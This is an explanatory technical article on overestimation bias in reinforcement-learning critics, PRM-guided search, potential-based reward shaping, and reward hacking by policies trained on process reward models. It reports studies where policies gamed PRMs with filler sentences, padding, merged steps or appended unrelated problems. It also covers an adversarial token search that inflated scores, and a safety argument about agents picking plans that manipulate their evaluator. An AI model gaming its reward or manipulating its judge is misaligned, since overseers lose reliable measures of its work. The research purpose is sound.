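Suppose an agent can choose between action A, worth 0.6, and action B, worth 0.5. The critic's estimate of each is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. The agent picks B only if the critic underrates A and overrates B, which happens a quarter of the time. If there are eight more actions like B, the critic almost certainly overrates at least one of the nine inferior actions. The agent then picks A only if the critic overrates A too, which happens about half the time.

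| Number of actions | Average estimate for the chosen action | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The extra options make the choice look better and turn out worse.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect in Q-learning, a method that updates its estimates with the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

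If the n actions in the next state are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the right-hand side is too high by an average of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ε = 0.2 and no discounting, the bias is 0.07 for two actions and 0.16 for ten. It disappears if the best action is so much better than the rest that no error can make another action look best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and small in games with few good moves. Writing is probably more like navigation, since a step in an argument can be written in many equally good ways.

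Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If every state has ten equally good actions and the same spread of errors, the bias b settles where

b = γ(b + 0.164)

With γ = 0.95 this gives b = 3.1, or 19 times the bias that a single maximum introduces. In a simulated robot task whose largest reward was 1, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one type of network overestimate its targets by 10 or more. They suggested relying more on the rewards actually received, as a higher λ does.

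Overestimation doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, note that raising every value equally would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. In practice the errors differ between states, and bootstrapping spreads a false ranking of those states. When they tested DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on 49 Atari games, it overestimated values in all of them. DQN still played Pong optimally, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply.

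### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

The bias arises because the same error affects both the choice of action and the value assigned to it. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separates the two by training two critics on different experience. Critic A's update is

Q_A(s, a) ← r + γQ_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, ·)

and critic B's update swaps their roles. If the critics' errors are independent, an action that A overrates gets no extra credit from B. In the example with ten actions, B's average estimate for the chosen action would be 0.55, which is its true average value. That is still below 0.6, the value of the best action. Van Hasselt proves that this double estimator never overestimates the best action's value on average and can underestimate it. It corrects the value passed on to earlier states, but A's errors still affect the choice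 of action.

A roulette simulation shows how large the overestimation can be. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, each losing about 5 cents on average, or walk away with no gain or loss. After every action's value had been updated 100,000 times, ordinary Q-learning's estimate for each bet was more than $22, or more than $9 with a learning rate that fell more slowly. Double Q-learning's estimates came close to the true values much sooner.

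The Atari version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of its own network as the second critic. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. However, scores fell in some games, including Centipede, where the score dropped from 63 to 21.

An older copy isn't independent enough when the policy changes slowly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, ran into this problem with simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at each joint. An agent can't list all such actions and compare them, so a separate policy network learns to output an action a = π(s) that the critic rates highly:

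∇J = E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) ∇π(s) ]

The first factor gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the critic's score, and the second gives the change in the policy's parameters that would move the action that way. The reward affects the policy only through the critic. If the critic overrates a poor action, the policy moves towards it, and the critic's next targets then include the inflated value.

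Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this feedback loop in an experiment with Hopper, a one-legged robot. They trained critics whose targets came from copies of the network updated at different speeds. With a fixed policy, all the critics settled at similar values. When the policy was also learning to maximise the critic's score, the values diverged if the copies were updated quickly. Prediction errors alone therefore did not cause the divergence.

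Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate as the target for both:

y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

where a′ is the policy's next action plus a little noise. The noise stops the policy from exploiting a narrow peak in the critic's score. TD3 also updates the policy only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics time to correct their errors.

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates can make the target too low, and *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says later experiments confirmed this bias. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation safer than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their errors. But a good action can stay underrated if the policy rarely tries it. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the full algorithm earned an average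 return of 4,185, compared with 850 when it used only one critic's estimate in the target. On HalfCheetah, using one estimate did slightly better, at 9,793 against 9,533, so how much overestimation matters depends on the task.

### When the agent can't test an overrated action

In all these examples the agent can try an action that the critic overrates, and the lower-than-predicted reward that follows lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction, because the agent learns from a fixed set of past experience. Suppose a hospital's records cover doses of a drug up to 10 milligrams, and patients did better on higher doses within that range. A critic might extrapolate and give its highest value to 50 milligrams. More training on the same records would not reveal the mistake, because they contain no outcomes for that dose. Using two critics may not help much either,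 since both could extrapolate in the same way.

Batch-constrained Q-learning limits the choice. It trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the data and takes the maximum only over actions from that model, give or take small adjustments:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ like those in the data

The agent can then combine good decisions from different records but can't choose an action far outside them. Conservative Q-learning changes the critic instead, by adding a penalty to its usual squared error:

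α( E[Q(s, a)] over highly rated actions − E[Q(s, a)] over actions in the data )

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the critic rates highly but the data don't support. If α is large enough, the critic provably doesn't overestimate the policy's average value. However, both methods can miss an action that is good but rare in the data. BSPO applies this approach to language models by giving unsupported tokens a very low value.

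### Searching for an answer with a value model or PRM

A language model can also maximise an evaluator's score without further training, by generating several candidates and keeping the ones with the highest scores. Best-of-n scores only complete responses. Beam search extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps those with the highest scores, and repeats. Tree search can also return to an earlier step and try another branch. Scoring partial solutions saves computation if the scores are accurate, but if an early step is scored too low, the search can discard the only route to the correct answer.

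Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling using two 7-billion-parameter models. They guided the beam search with either a value model, which predicted whether a partial solution would succeed, or a PRM. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct complete solution.

Search was well ahead when each method produced one solution, but behind when each produced 32. With 32 solutions, search using the PRM trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on the harder MATH. Search did worst on the hard problems it was supposed to help with. At the highest difficulty level of MATH, search using the value model was 7 points ahead with one solution and 24 behind with 32. It was 33 behind with 32 solutions when the value model had been trained without problems of that level.

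Generating more candidates at each step, while still keeping eight, did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it. Yu and colleagues traced most of the value model's failures to selection. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, the search at some step discarded all the partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer.

Coverage favours repeated sampling because it doesn't require selecting the correct solution at the end. Solutions from a beam search also share many of their early steps, so 32 of them are less varied than 32 independent attempts. The gap in coverage therefore overstates how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing search, though the discarded solutions show that the evaluator did make mistakes.

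Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of the final answer. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model and its matching PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
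| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 samples correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search used much more compute than best-of-8, but the difference in performance was not significant. Choosing from 20 candidates at each step instead of 6 did not improve results, although a perfect evaluator should benefit from more options. The last row shows that the model often wrote a correct solution that the PRM did not rank first.

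The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues' version of Monte Carlo tree search partly avoids this weakness because it completes each candidate and uses only the PRM's score for the finished solution.

*LiteSearch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an early error that misleads search. The problem asks for the profit on a renovated house. A value model scored the first step of a correct solution at 0.33 and the first step of a wrong one at 0.62. By the last step, it scored the correct solution at 0.97 and the wrong one at 0.35, but a search guided by the early scores would already have favoured the wrong branch. On GSM8K, the paper's guided search got 82.3 per cent of problems right, while picking the most highly rated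 of 20 complete solutions got 83.3. Adding up the scores of all the solutions that gave the same answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total, got 84.3, as this method reduces the influence of a single overrated solution. The guided search was still efficient, since it generated about a fifth as much text.

### How the risk grows with width and depth

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive how often random errors should mislead a search that keeps one candidate at each step. Suppose v candidates can still lead to the right answer and d are dead ends. Let g be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before random noise, measured in standard deviations of that noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then for any number a,

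P(search picks a dead end) ≥ Φ(a)^v × [1 − Φ(a + g)^d]

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The first factor is the chance that the noise in every viable candidate's score stays below a cutoff, and the second is the chance that at least one dead end scores high enough to beat them all. With eight viable candidates, eight dead ends and g = 1, the best choice of a gives a risk of at least 4 per cent. With two viable candidates and 14 dead ends, the risk is at least 30 per cent. Noisy scores are therefore most dangerous when the model rarely writes a good step, which is also when a search would be most useful.

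The risk accumulates because this search can't return to a candidate it has discarded. If each of 30 steps carries a 2 per cent risk, the search loses every route to the answer 45 per cent of the time. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one is viable, but also adds dead ends that might score too high by chance. Keeping several candidates helps, because several dead ends then have to outscore every viable one.

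The calculation assumes independent errors, whereas a PRM is likely to make the same mistake about similar steps. Joo and Klabjan address shared errors by choosing the set of candidates that maximises

sum of scores − B √(sum of similarities between the chosen candidates)

The second term is the largest total error the set could contain if similar candidates have similar errors and B limits the size of those errors. It makes the search less likely to keep several versions of one overrated idea.

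On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Method | Budget of 16 | Budget of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM-guided beam search | 72.4% | 76.6% |
| Best-of-n | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Beam search with the similarity penalty | 76.8% | 78.8% |

More search improved accuracy here, even for ordinary beam search. With a second model and a budget of 64, ordinary beam search also beat best-of-n on all four benchmarks. At these budgets, then, search guided by a flawed PRM does not always reduce accuracy or do worse than best-of-n. In a smaller test on 100 problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores cut the ordinary search's accuracy by 12.7 per cent and the penalised search's by 1.4 per cent.

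### Agents that search for highly rated plans

Some AI safety researchers extend the same reasoning to much more capable agents. They consider an agent that evaluates every possible plan and carries out the one that its evaluator, perhaps a model of a human judge, rates highest. Some plans may score well because their wording manipulates the judge, and a powerful enough search would find them. No one knows how to build an evaluator that is reliable on every possible input. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid agents whose goal is a high evaluation, rather than rely on making the evaluator perfect.

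*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies the main system's training signal. The risk is lower if the main system's optimisation is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is an interpretability tool that only checks for hidden goals. The risk also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computing power it has to find an exploit.

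One objection is that competition leaves designers little choice, because an agent that searches for the best plan will outperform one that doesn't. Defenders of the argument answer that unlimited search is wasteful, because the agent has to work to protect its evaluator from its own planning, and that a moderate search over sensible plans might achieve more.

Another objection is that any capable agent has to compare plans somehow, so it will always search for inputs that its value function overrates. The usual answer is that wanting an outcome is different from wanting a high estimate of it. Someone who wants a million dollars doesn't normally plan to trick themselves into believing they have it, because they can foresee that it would leave them no richer. An agent could likewise reject a plan to tamper with its evaluator if it judged the plan by its real consequences. This answer works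 less well when the evaluator is simply wrong about a plan's consequences, because the agent can then choose a bad plan without intending to deceive.

A third objection is that people can label exploits as they appear and retrain the evaluator. Whether that is enough depends on how many examples the evaluator needs and whether people can recognise an exploit before it does serious harm.

The search experiments provide only limited evidence on this dispute. They show that selection favours an evaluator's errors, but the candidates come from a model trained to write ordinary solutions. If that model writes a particular exploit once in a million samples, the chance of finding it among 64 is less than 1 in 15,000. Reinforcement learning can remove this protection, because each time the policy receives a high reward for an exploit, it becomes more likely to write that exploit again.

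A policy trained with PPO doesn't search for plans that its critic rates highly. It keeps the behaviour that training reinforced, even if developers discard the critic afterwards. The policy and critic learn different things from the same rewards, so they can generalise differently. The critic may greatly overrate an unfamiliar kind of response that the policy has no tendency to produce. If developers use the critic to guide search after training, that error can then affect what the system does.

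## Why does adding up scores for each reasoning step invite exploitation?

A sum of step scores grows with the number of steps, so the policy can get a higher total reward by writing extra steps that score well, whether or not they help it reach the answer. This can happen even if every score is accurate, in which case the fault is in how training uses the scores, not in the PRM.

### A value paid out as reward

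PRMs either predict whether a step is correct or behave like value functions and predict eventual success (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*). The second kind needs no human labels for steps, because Monte Carlo values can serve as the labels. Such a label estimates the Q-value of the step, Q^π(s, a), with a whole reasoning step as the action (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024, *Rewarding Progress*).

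Suppose a PRM of this kind gives 0.9 to every step of a solution, meaning that nine attempts in ten would succeed from there. If training adds up these scores as the reward, a five-step solution gets 4.5 and a ten-step solution gets 9.0, although both are equally likely to be right. Each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds, so the sum counts that chance once per step. A policy that maximises this sum learns to stay in high-scoring states for as long as it can, instead of learning to finish with a correct answer.

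Comparing responses with one another doesn't help. In a group of these two solutions, the mean is 6.75, so the longer one is 2.25 above it and the shorter one 2.25 below. Subtracting 1 from every step's score only reverses the incentive. Five steps then total −0.5 and ten total −1.0, so the policy does best by writing as little as possible. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but padding can then dilute a mistake. One step scored 0.1 among steps scored 0.9 lowers the average to 0.74 in a five-step solution but only to 0.82 in a ten-step one.

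### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

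Klassen's lecture slides give a numerical version of the case. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat the trip forever. If each move backwards also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule for reward shaping, the idea that Schulman and colleagues used to interpret GAE. The added reward for each move is the change in a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state:

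F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a reward that is a difference in potential doesn't change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the task, any other added reward might make a worse policy optimal. They trace several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that were not differences in potential.

The reason is a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that ends after N moves:

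Σ γⁱ [ rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ) ] = Σ γⁱ rᵢ + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), summed over i from 0 to N−1

The sum adds each intermediate state's potential when the policy enters that state and subtracts it when the policy leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The first, Φ(s₀), depends on the prompt, which the policy doesn't control, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher.

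If γ = 1 and the PRM's score is the potential, with 0.6 for the prompt and 0.9 after every step, the first step now earns 0.3 and each later step earns nothing. The total is 0.3 whether there are five steps or ten.

Klassen adds in the slides that the result covers every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Klassen also suggests that a good potential approximates the value of each state under the best policy, because little then remains to be learned. A PRM that predicts eventual success is therefore a sensible choice of potential, although it makes a poor reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction in robotics, between using Φ itself as the reward and rewarding only improvement in Φ.

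Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the stronger result that, for several standard algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that learns without them but starts with Q-values based on Φ. A PRM used this way acts as the critic's initial value estimate. If that estimate is wrong, learning may be slow, but the real rewards can still correct it.

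### Why the last potential must be zero

If Φ(s_N) is the PRM's score for the finished solution, that term of the sum stays in the objective, so the policy can still raise its total by ending on text that the PRM overrates.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the added reward, moving from a state with zero potential to the first ending earns 1,000γ, and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the worthless ending scores higher for any γ above 10/99. An earlier proposal was to give no added reward for the final move, but Grześ shows that this fails because the potentials of the states just before the end can differ just as much. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes the problem.

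Language models are especially exposed to this because every response, whether complete or cut off by the length limit, ends in its own final state. With a final potential of zero, the last step in the earlier example earns 0 − 0.9, and the total is −0.6 for any number of steps. The verifier's reward for the answer then determines which response is better.

Differences in potential therefore can't replace a verifier. With no other reward, every response to a prompt would earn the same −0.6 and the policy would have nothing to learn. The theorem guarantees only that adding these differences to an existing reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Anyone who trains on a PRM alone has to choose which of its scores to leave in the objective.

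### Keeping only the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, chose the lowest. Their method, PURE, borrows the idea from search, where people who rank finished solutions with a PRM often judge each one by its weakest step. PURE maximises

E[ min(r₁, …, rₙ) ]

where rᵢ is the PRM's score for step i. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is r_w when t ≤ w and zero afterwards. The steps that led up to the worst one share its score, and those that came after it get neither credit nor blame. The return can never leave the range of a single score, whereas the range of a sum widens with every step.

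To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and then add them up as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The fraction is a softmax weight that is larger for lower scores. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the other scores shrink to zero, so the ordinary sum approaches the minimum. They used T = 0.1, which gave a better average score (45.6) than 0.01 or 1 (both 42.8) in a test on one model.

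In one nine-step response from their training runs, the first three steps plan a solution and the other six carry it out but go wrong. When the step scores are summed, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training would make the planning more likely and the solving less likely, even though the planning led to a wrong answer. Under PURE's transform with T = 1, all nine returns are negative, and the lowest, −0.32, falls on the first incorrect step.

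Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, a set of human judgements of individual reasoning steps. Its scores therefore measure correctness rather than the chance of success, and they can be negative. A correct but useless step can still score well, so summing the scores can again reward padding. They trained the policies on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight responses to each prompt and RLOO-style advantages. In the mixed runs, a verifier also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

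With sums, training collapsed at step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the extra answers. By step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before any training. The minimum gave these averages:

| Base model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM and answers to 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
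| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM also needed about 30 per cent as many steps as the verifier-only runs to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The mixed run's average of 53.3 overstates its advantage, because nearly all of its lead comes from one small contest set, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two runs scored 60. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45.3 and 46.0. The mixed reward also came first on the other two base models, by two to three points, so some advantage is probably real.

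The table shows the best saved checkpoint of each run, which matters most for the runs with a PRM alone. In the PRM-only run, the rate of correct answers fell sharply at step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every PRM-only experiment and concluded that using the minimum delays it but doesn't prevent it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an agent policy, whose process reward kept rising after its success rate had peaked and begun to fall.

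### Three exploits with three different causes

Cheng and colleagues sort the exploits they saw into three kinds. In the first, the policy thinks about the problem but never solves it. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps about which identities to apply and never put in a number. The PRM gave planning steps high scores, above those for solution steps, where mistakes are easier to make, but the exploit arose mainly because summing the scores widened that gap.

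In the second kind, the whole response is a single step. PURE treats a blank line as the boundary between steps, and the policy learned to stop writing blank lines, so the PRM could hardly judge its solutions step by step. One such response calculates a triangle's median at length without a blank line and arrives at √545, when the correct answer is 30.

This exploit came from the choice of baseline. In an alternative version of the method, Cheng and colleagues took the average process reward per step in the other responses and subtracted it from the reward of every step. Suppose each of the other responses has six steps and earns 0.6 in total, so that the average is 0.1 per step. Three new responses also earn 0.6 each, but at the first step their advantages differ:

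- one step: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- six steps: 0.6 − 0.6 = 0
- twelve steps: 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6

The average of 0.1 would be a harmless baseline if it were subtracted once, because it comes from other responses. But the formula subtracts it for every step, so the policy can reduce the total subtracted by leaving out line breaks. The amount subtracted per step also rises as the policy adapts. Once the other responses have two steps each and still earn 0.6, the average per step is 0.3, and a six-step response gets 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. If typical rewards were negative, the bias would favour more steps instead.

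PURE's final version computes one baseline from the other responses and subtracts it from the return once, however many steps the response has. It also divides by the maximum length instead of each response's own length, which avoids a similar bias. The one-step exploit shows that something other than a faulty reward or a faulty critic can mislead a policy. The PRM was the same with either baseline and neither version needs a critic, so the error came from how the update was calculated from R̂.

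In the third kind, the response contains no reasoning. The policy writes only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues found that this was the most common exploit in PRM-only training and that it caused the failure at step 270. They attribute it to an error in the PRM, which processes text from left to right and gives the polite phrase a high score with no information about whether a solution will follow.

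Using the minimum step score may make this ending more attractive, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step independently has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.1, the expected minimum is 0.82 for one step, 0.57 for five and 0.38 for ten. PURE therefore replaces the incentive to pad with an incentive to write less. Stored answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep the main mixed run stable, presumably because "Thank you." never matches one.

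### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues keep the value-predicting PRM but reward the change in its prediction. They define the progress made by step h as

A^μ(s_h, a_h) = Q^μ(s_h, a_h) − Q^μ(s_h₋₁, a_h₋₁)

where μ, the prover, is a second policy that tries to finish the partial solution. Restating the question earns about nothing, since the prover is as likely to succeed afterwards as before. A trained model predicts this quantity, and each step's update has the weight Q^π + αA^μ. The first term is the usual credit for the final answer, and α sets the size of the bonus.

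Another experiment used the value itself, Q^μ, in place of A^μ. In several runs the policy learned to open every response with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and seldom got further than a hasty formula. It never stopped doing this, although correct answers would have earned more reward.

The number of steps can't explain that failure, because this update credits each step with its own score and does not add the scores of later steps. The expected update is the same with Q^μ as with A^μ, since the two differ only by the prover's value for the state, which works as a baseline. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. A score that is never negative makes whatever step the policy samples more likely, and a frequent opening can come to dominate before the policy has sampled enough alternatives. Using a value as the score can therefore change the objective when training adds up the scores,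 and add noise when it doesn't.

This way of giving credit also explains why the choice of prover matters. If each step also received the progress of all later steps, the bonuses would telescope to the correctness of the final answer minus the prover's value for the prompt, so on average they would only magnify the outcome reward, whichever prover produced them. Because each step receives only its own progress, the bonus changes the direction of the update, and the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Setlur and colleagues accept losing that guarantee because exploration is faster when a good step can gain probability even in a response that ends wrongly.

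They prove that, with small updates, the improvement from one update is at least roughly proportional to

E[ Var(A^μ) + E(A^μ A^π) ]

where the variance and the inner average run over the steps the policy might take. A useful prover has to distinguish good steps from bad ones and must not disagree too strongly with the policy's own advantages. If the prover is the policy itself, the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone, apart from its size. A prover that nearly always succeeds is no better, because almost no step changes its chances.

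For example, a prover that takes the best of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q^π)ᴷ, where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success. Suppose a step raises Q^π from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, more than twice the policy's own gain. With K = 32, it rises only from 0.966 to 0.999, a gain of about 0.03.

According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier attempts to use automatically trained PRMs as rewards had gained only 1 to 2 per cent over outcome rewards. With their progress rewards, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters gained more than 7 per cent in test accuracy over outcome rewards and learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both. Since all these runs also rewarded correct final answers, they don't show whether progress rewards would hold up alone. The learned predictor also makes errors,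 and if a designer rewarded progress but ignored setbacks, the model could earn reward by repeatedly losing and regaining ground, as in the bicycle example.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without a PRM

DeepSeek avoided the problem by not using a PRM for reasoning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the original report on DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among its failed early attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained separately to stay up to date. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applies the objections about reward hacking and retraining to all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that score only the outcome. The model learned mathematics and programming from answer checks,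 test cases and a small set of format rules.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that summing the scores is partly to blame, since changing only how training combined them delayed the breakdown from step 25 to step 270. That would still not have been enough for DeepSeek. Both projects used 512 responses per step, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps. A PRM that holds up for 270 steps would have covered less than 3 per cent of that run. Developers can stop a short run before the hacking starts, but a long run needs a reward that remains reliable under far more optimisation.

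DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

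## What do policies learn when a process reward model is their only judge?

A policy trained only on a PRM's scores tends to produce whatever the PRM overrates, which may be a polished but wrong solution, a single harmless sentence or an empty reply. In some runs this took fewer than 100 updates. Other runs made the policy better at mathematics, and a few improved it more than training on checked answers did. In most of those, the policy could already solve a fair share of the problems.

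### Edits, optimised text and training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of PRM under increasing pressure. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen's PRM is designed to find the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score as the reward.

They began by editing existing solutions, or the questions above them, and measuring how far the score moved on a scale from 0 to 1:

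| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly changes either PRM's scores, which is the desired result. The other edits make the solution inconsistent with its question or its own premises, yet several of them lower the score surprisingly little. The paper describes Skywork's PRM as reliably detecting swapped questions, but an average drop of 0.20 seems too small to support that.

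Next, they used the PRMs' weights to search for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, a 100-token string raised the average score of eight flawed solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. On the 7-billion-parameter version, a 100-token string raised the average only from 0.32 to 0.38, and on Qwen's PRM the score fell slightly.

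Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, using GRPO, which has no critic, with PRM scores as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

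The PRM that best withstood the token search failed fastest in training. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, so the flawed steps still set the lowest score, but a policy can learn to leave those steps out.

### How much of the gain was style?

The policy trained on Skywork's PRM still wrote full solutions, so its higher scores could have reflected better reasoning that fell short of the right answer. To check, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after the rewording. Rewording therefore removed 43 per cent of the gain.

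Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02, so a drop of 0.169 suggests that the policy had learned phrasing that this PRM scores highly. The other 57 per cent survived rewording, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Reward for a confident false claim or an elaborate layout would survive too, and accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

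Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, whose score dropped sharply when the numbers no longer matched the question. The training runs are also a harsh test, because a policy this small may have had little room to improve whatever the reward. An accuracy of 3 to 4 per cent on AIME 2024 is about one of its 30 problems. A run rewarded by checking answers would have shown how much the policy could improve.

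A PRM's mistakes also matter more on hard problems. Suppose a hypothetical PRM gives a high score to 90 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the policy solves half the problems, 90 per cent of its highly scored solutions are correct. If it solves 3 per cent, only 22 per cent are, and training mostly reinforces wrong solutions. The results for two PRMs and one weak policy don't show how often PRM training fails in general.

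### The way scores are combined shapes the exploit

When the reward is the PRM's score for the last step, earlier mistakes don't lower the reward as long as the PRM gives the ending a high score. This reward favours long and impressive solutions. Using the lowest step score as the reward favours stopping early, as happened in PURE.

The result also depends on what the PRM predicts. An accurate predictor of success would score that opening sentence near zero on an AIME problem, because this policy almost never goes on to succeed. A PRM that detects mistakes would correctly flag none in it. Qwen's PRM therefore arguably scored the sentence correctly, and the error was in treating the absence of mistakes as a solution. Tiwari and colleagues changed the PRM and the method of combining scores at the same time, so their runs can't separate the two effects.

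Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, kept the PRM fixed and varied how they turned its judgements into a reward. Their PRM is a language model that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. Without extra safeguards, different rewards taught the policy different tricks:

| Reward | What the policy learned |
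|---|---|
| Final verdict alone | To follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | To split simple operations into many steps |
| Final verdict blended with step scores divided by the number of steps | To put the whole solution into one step |

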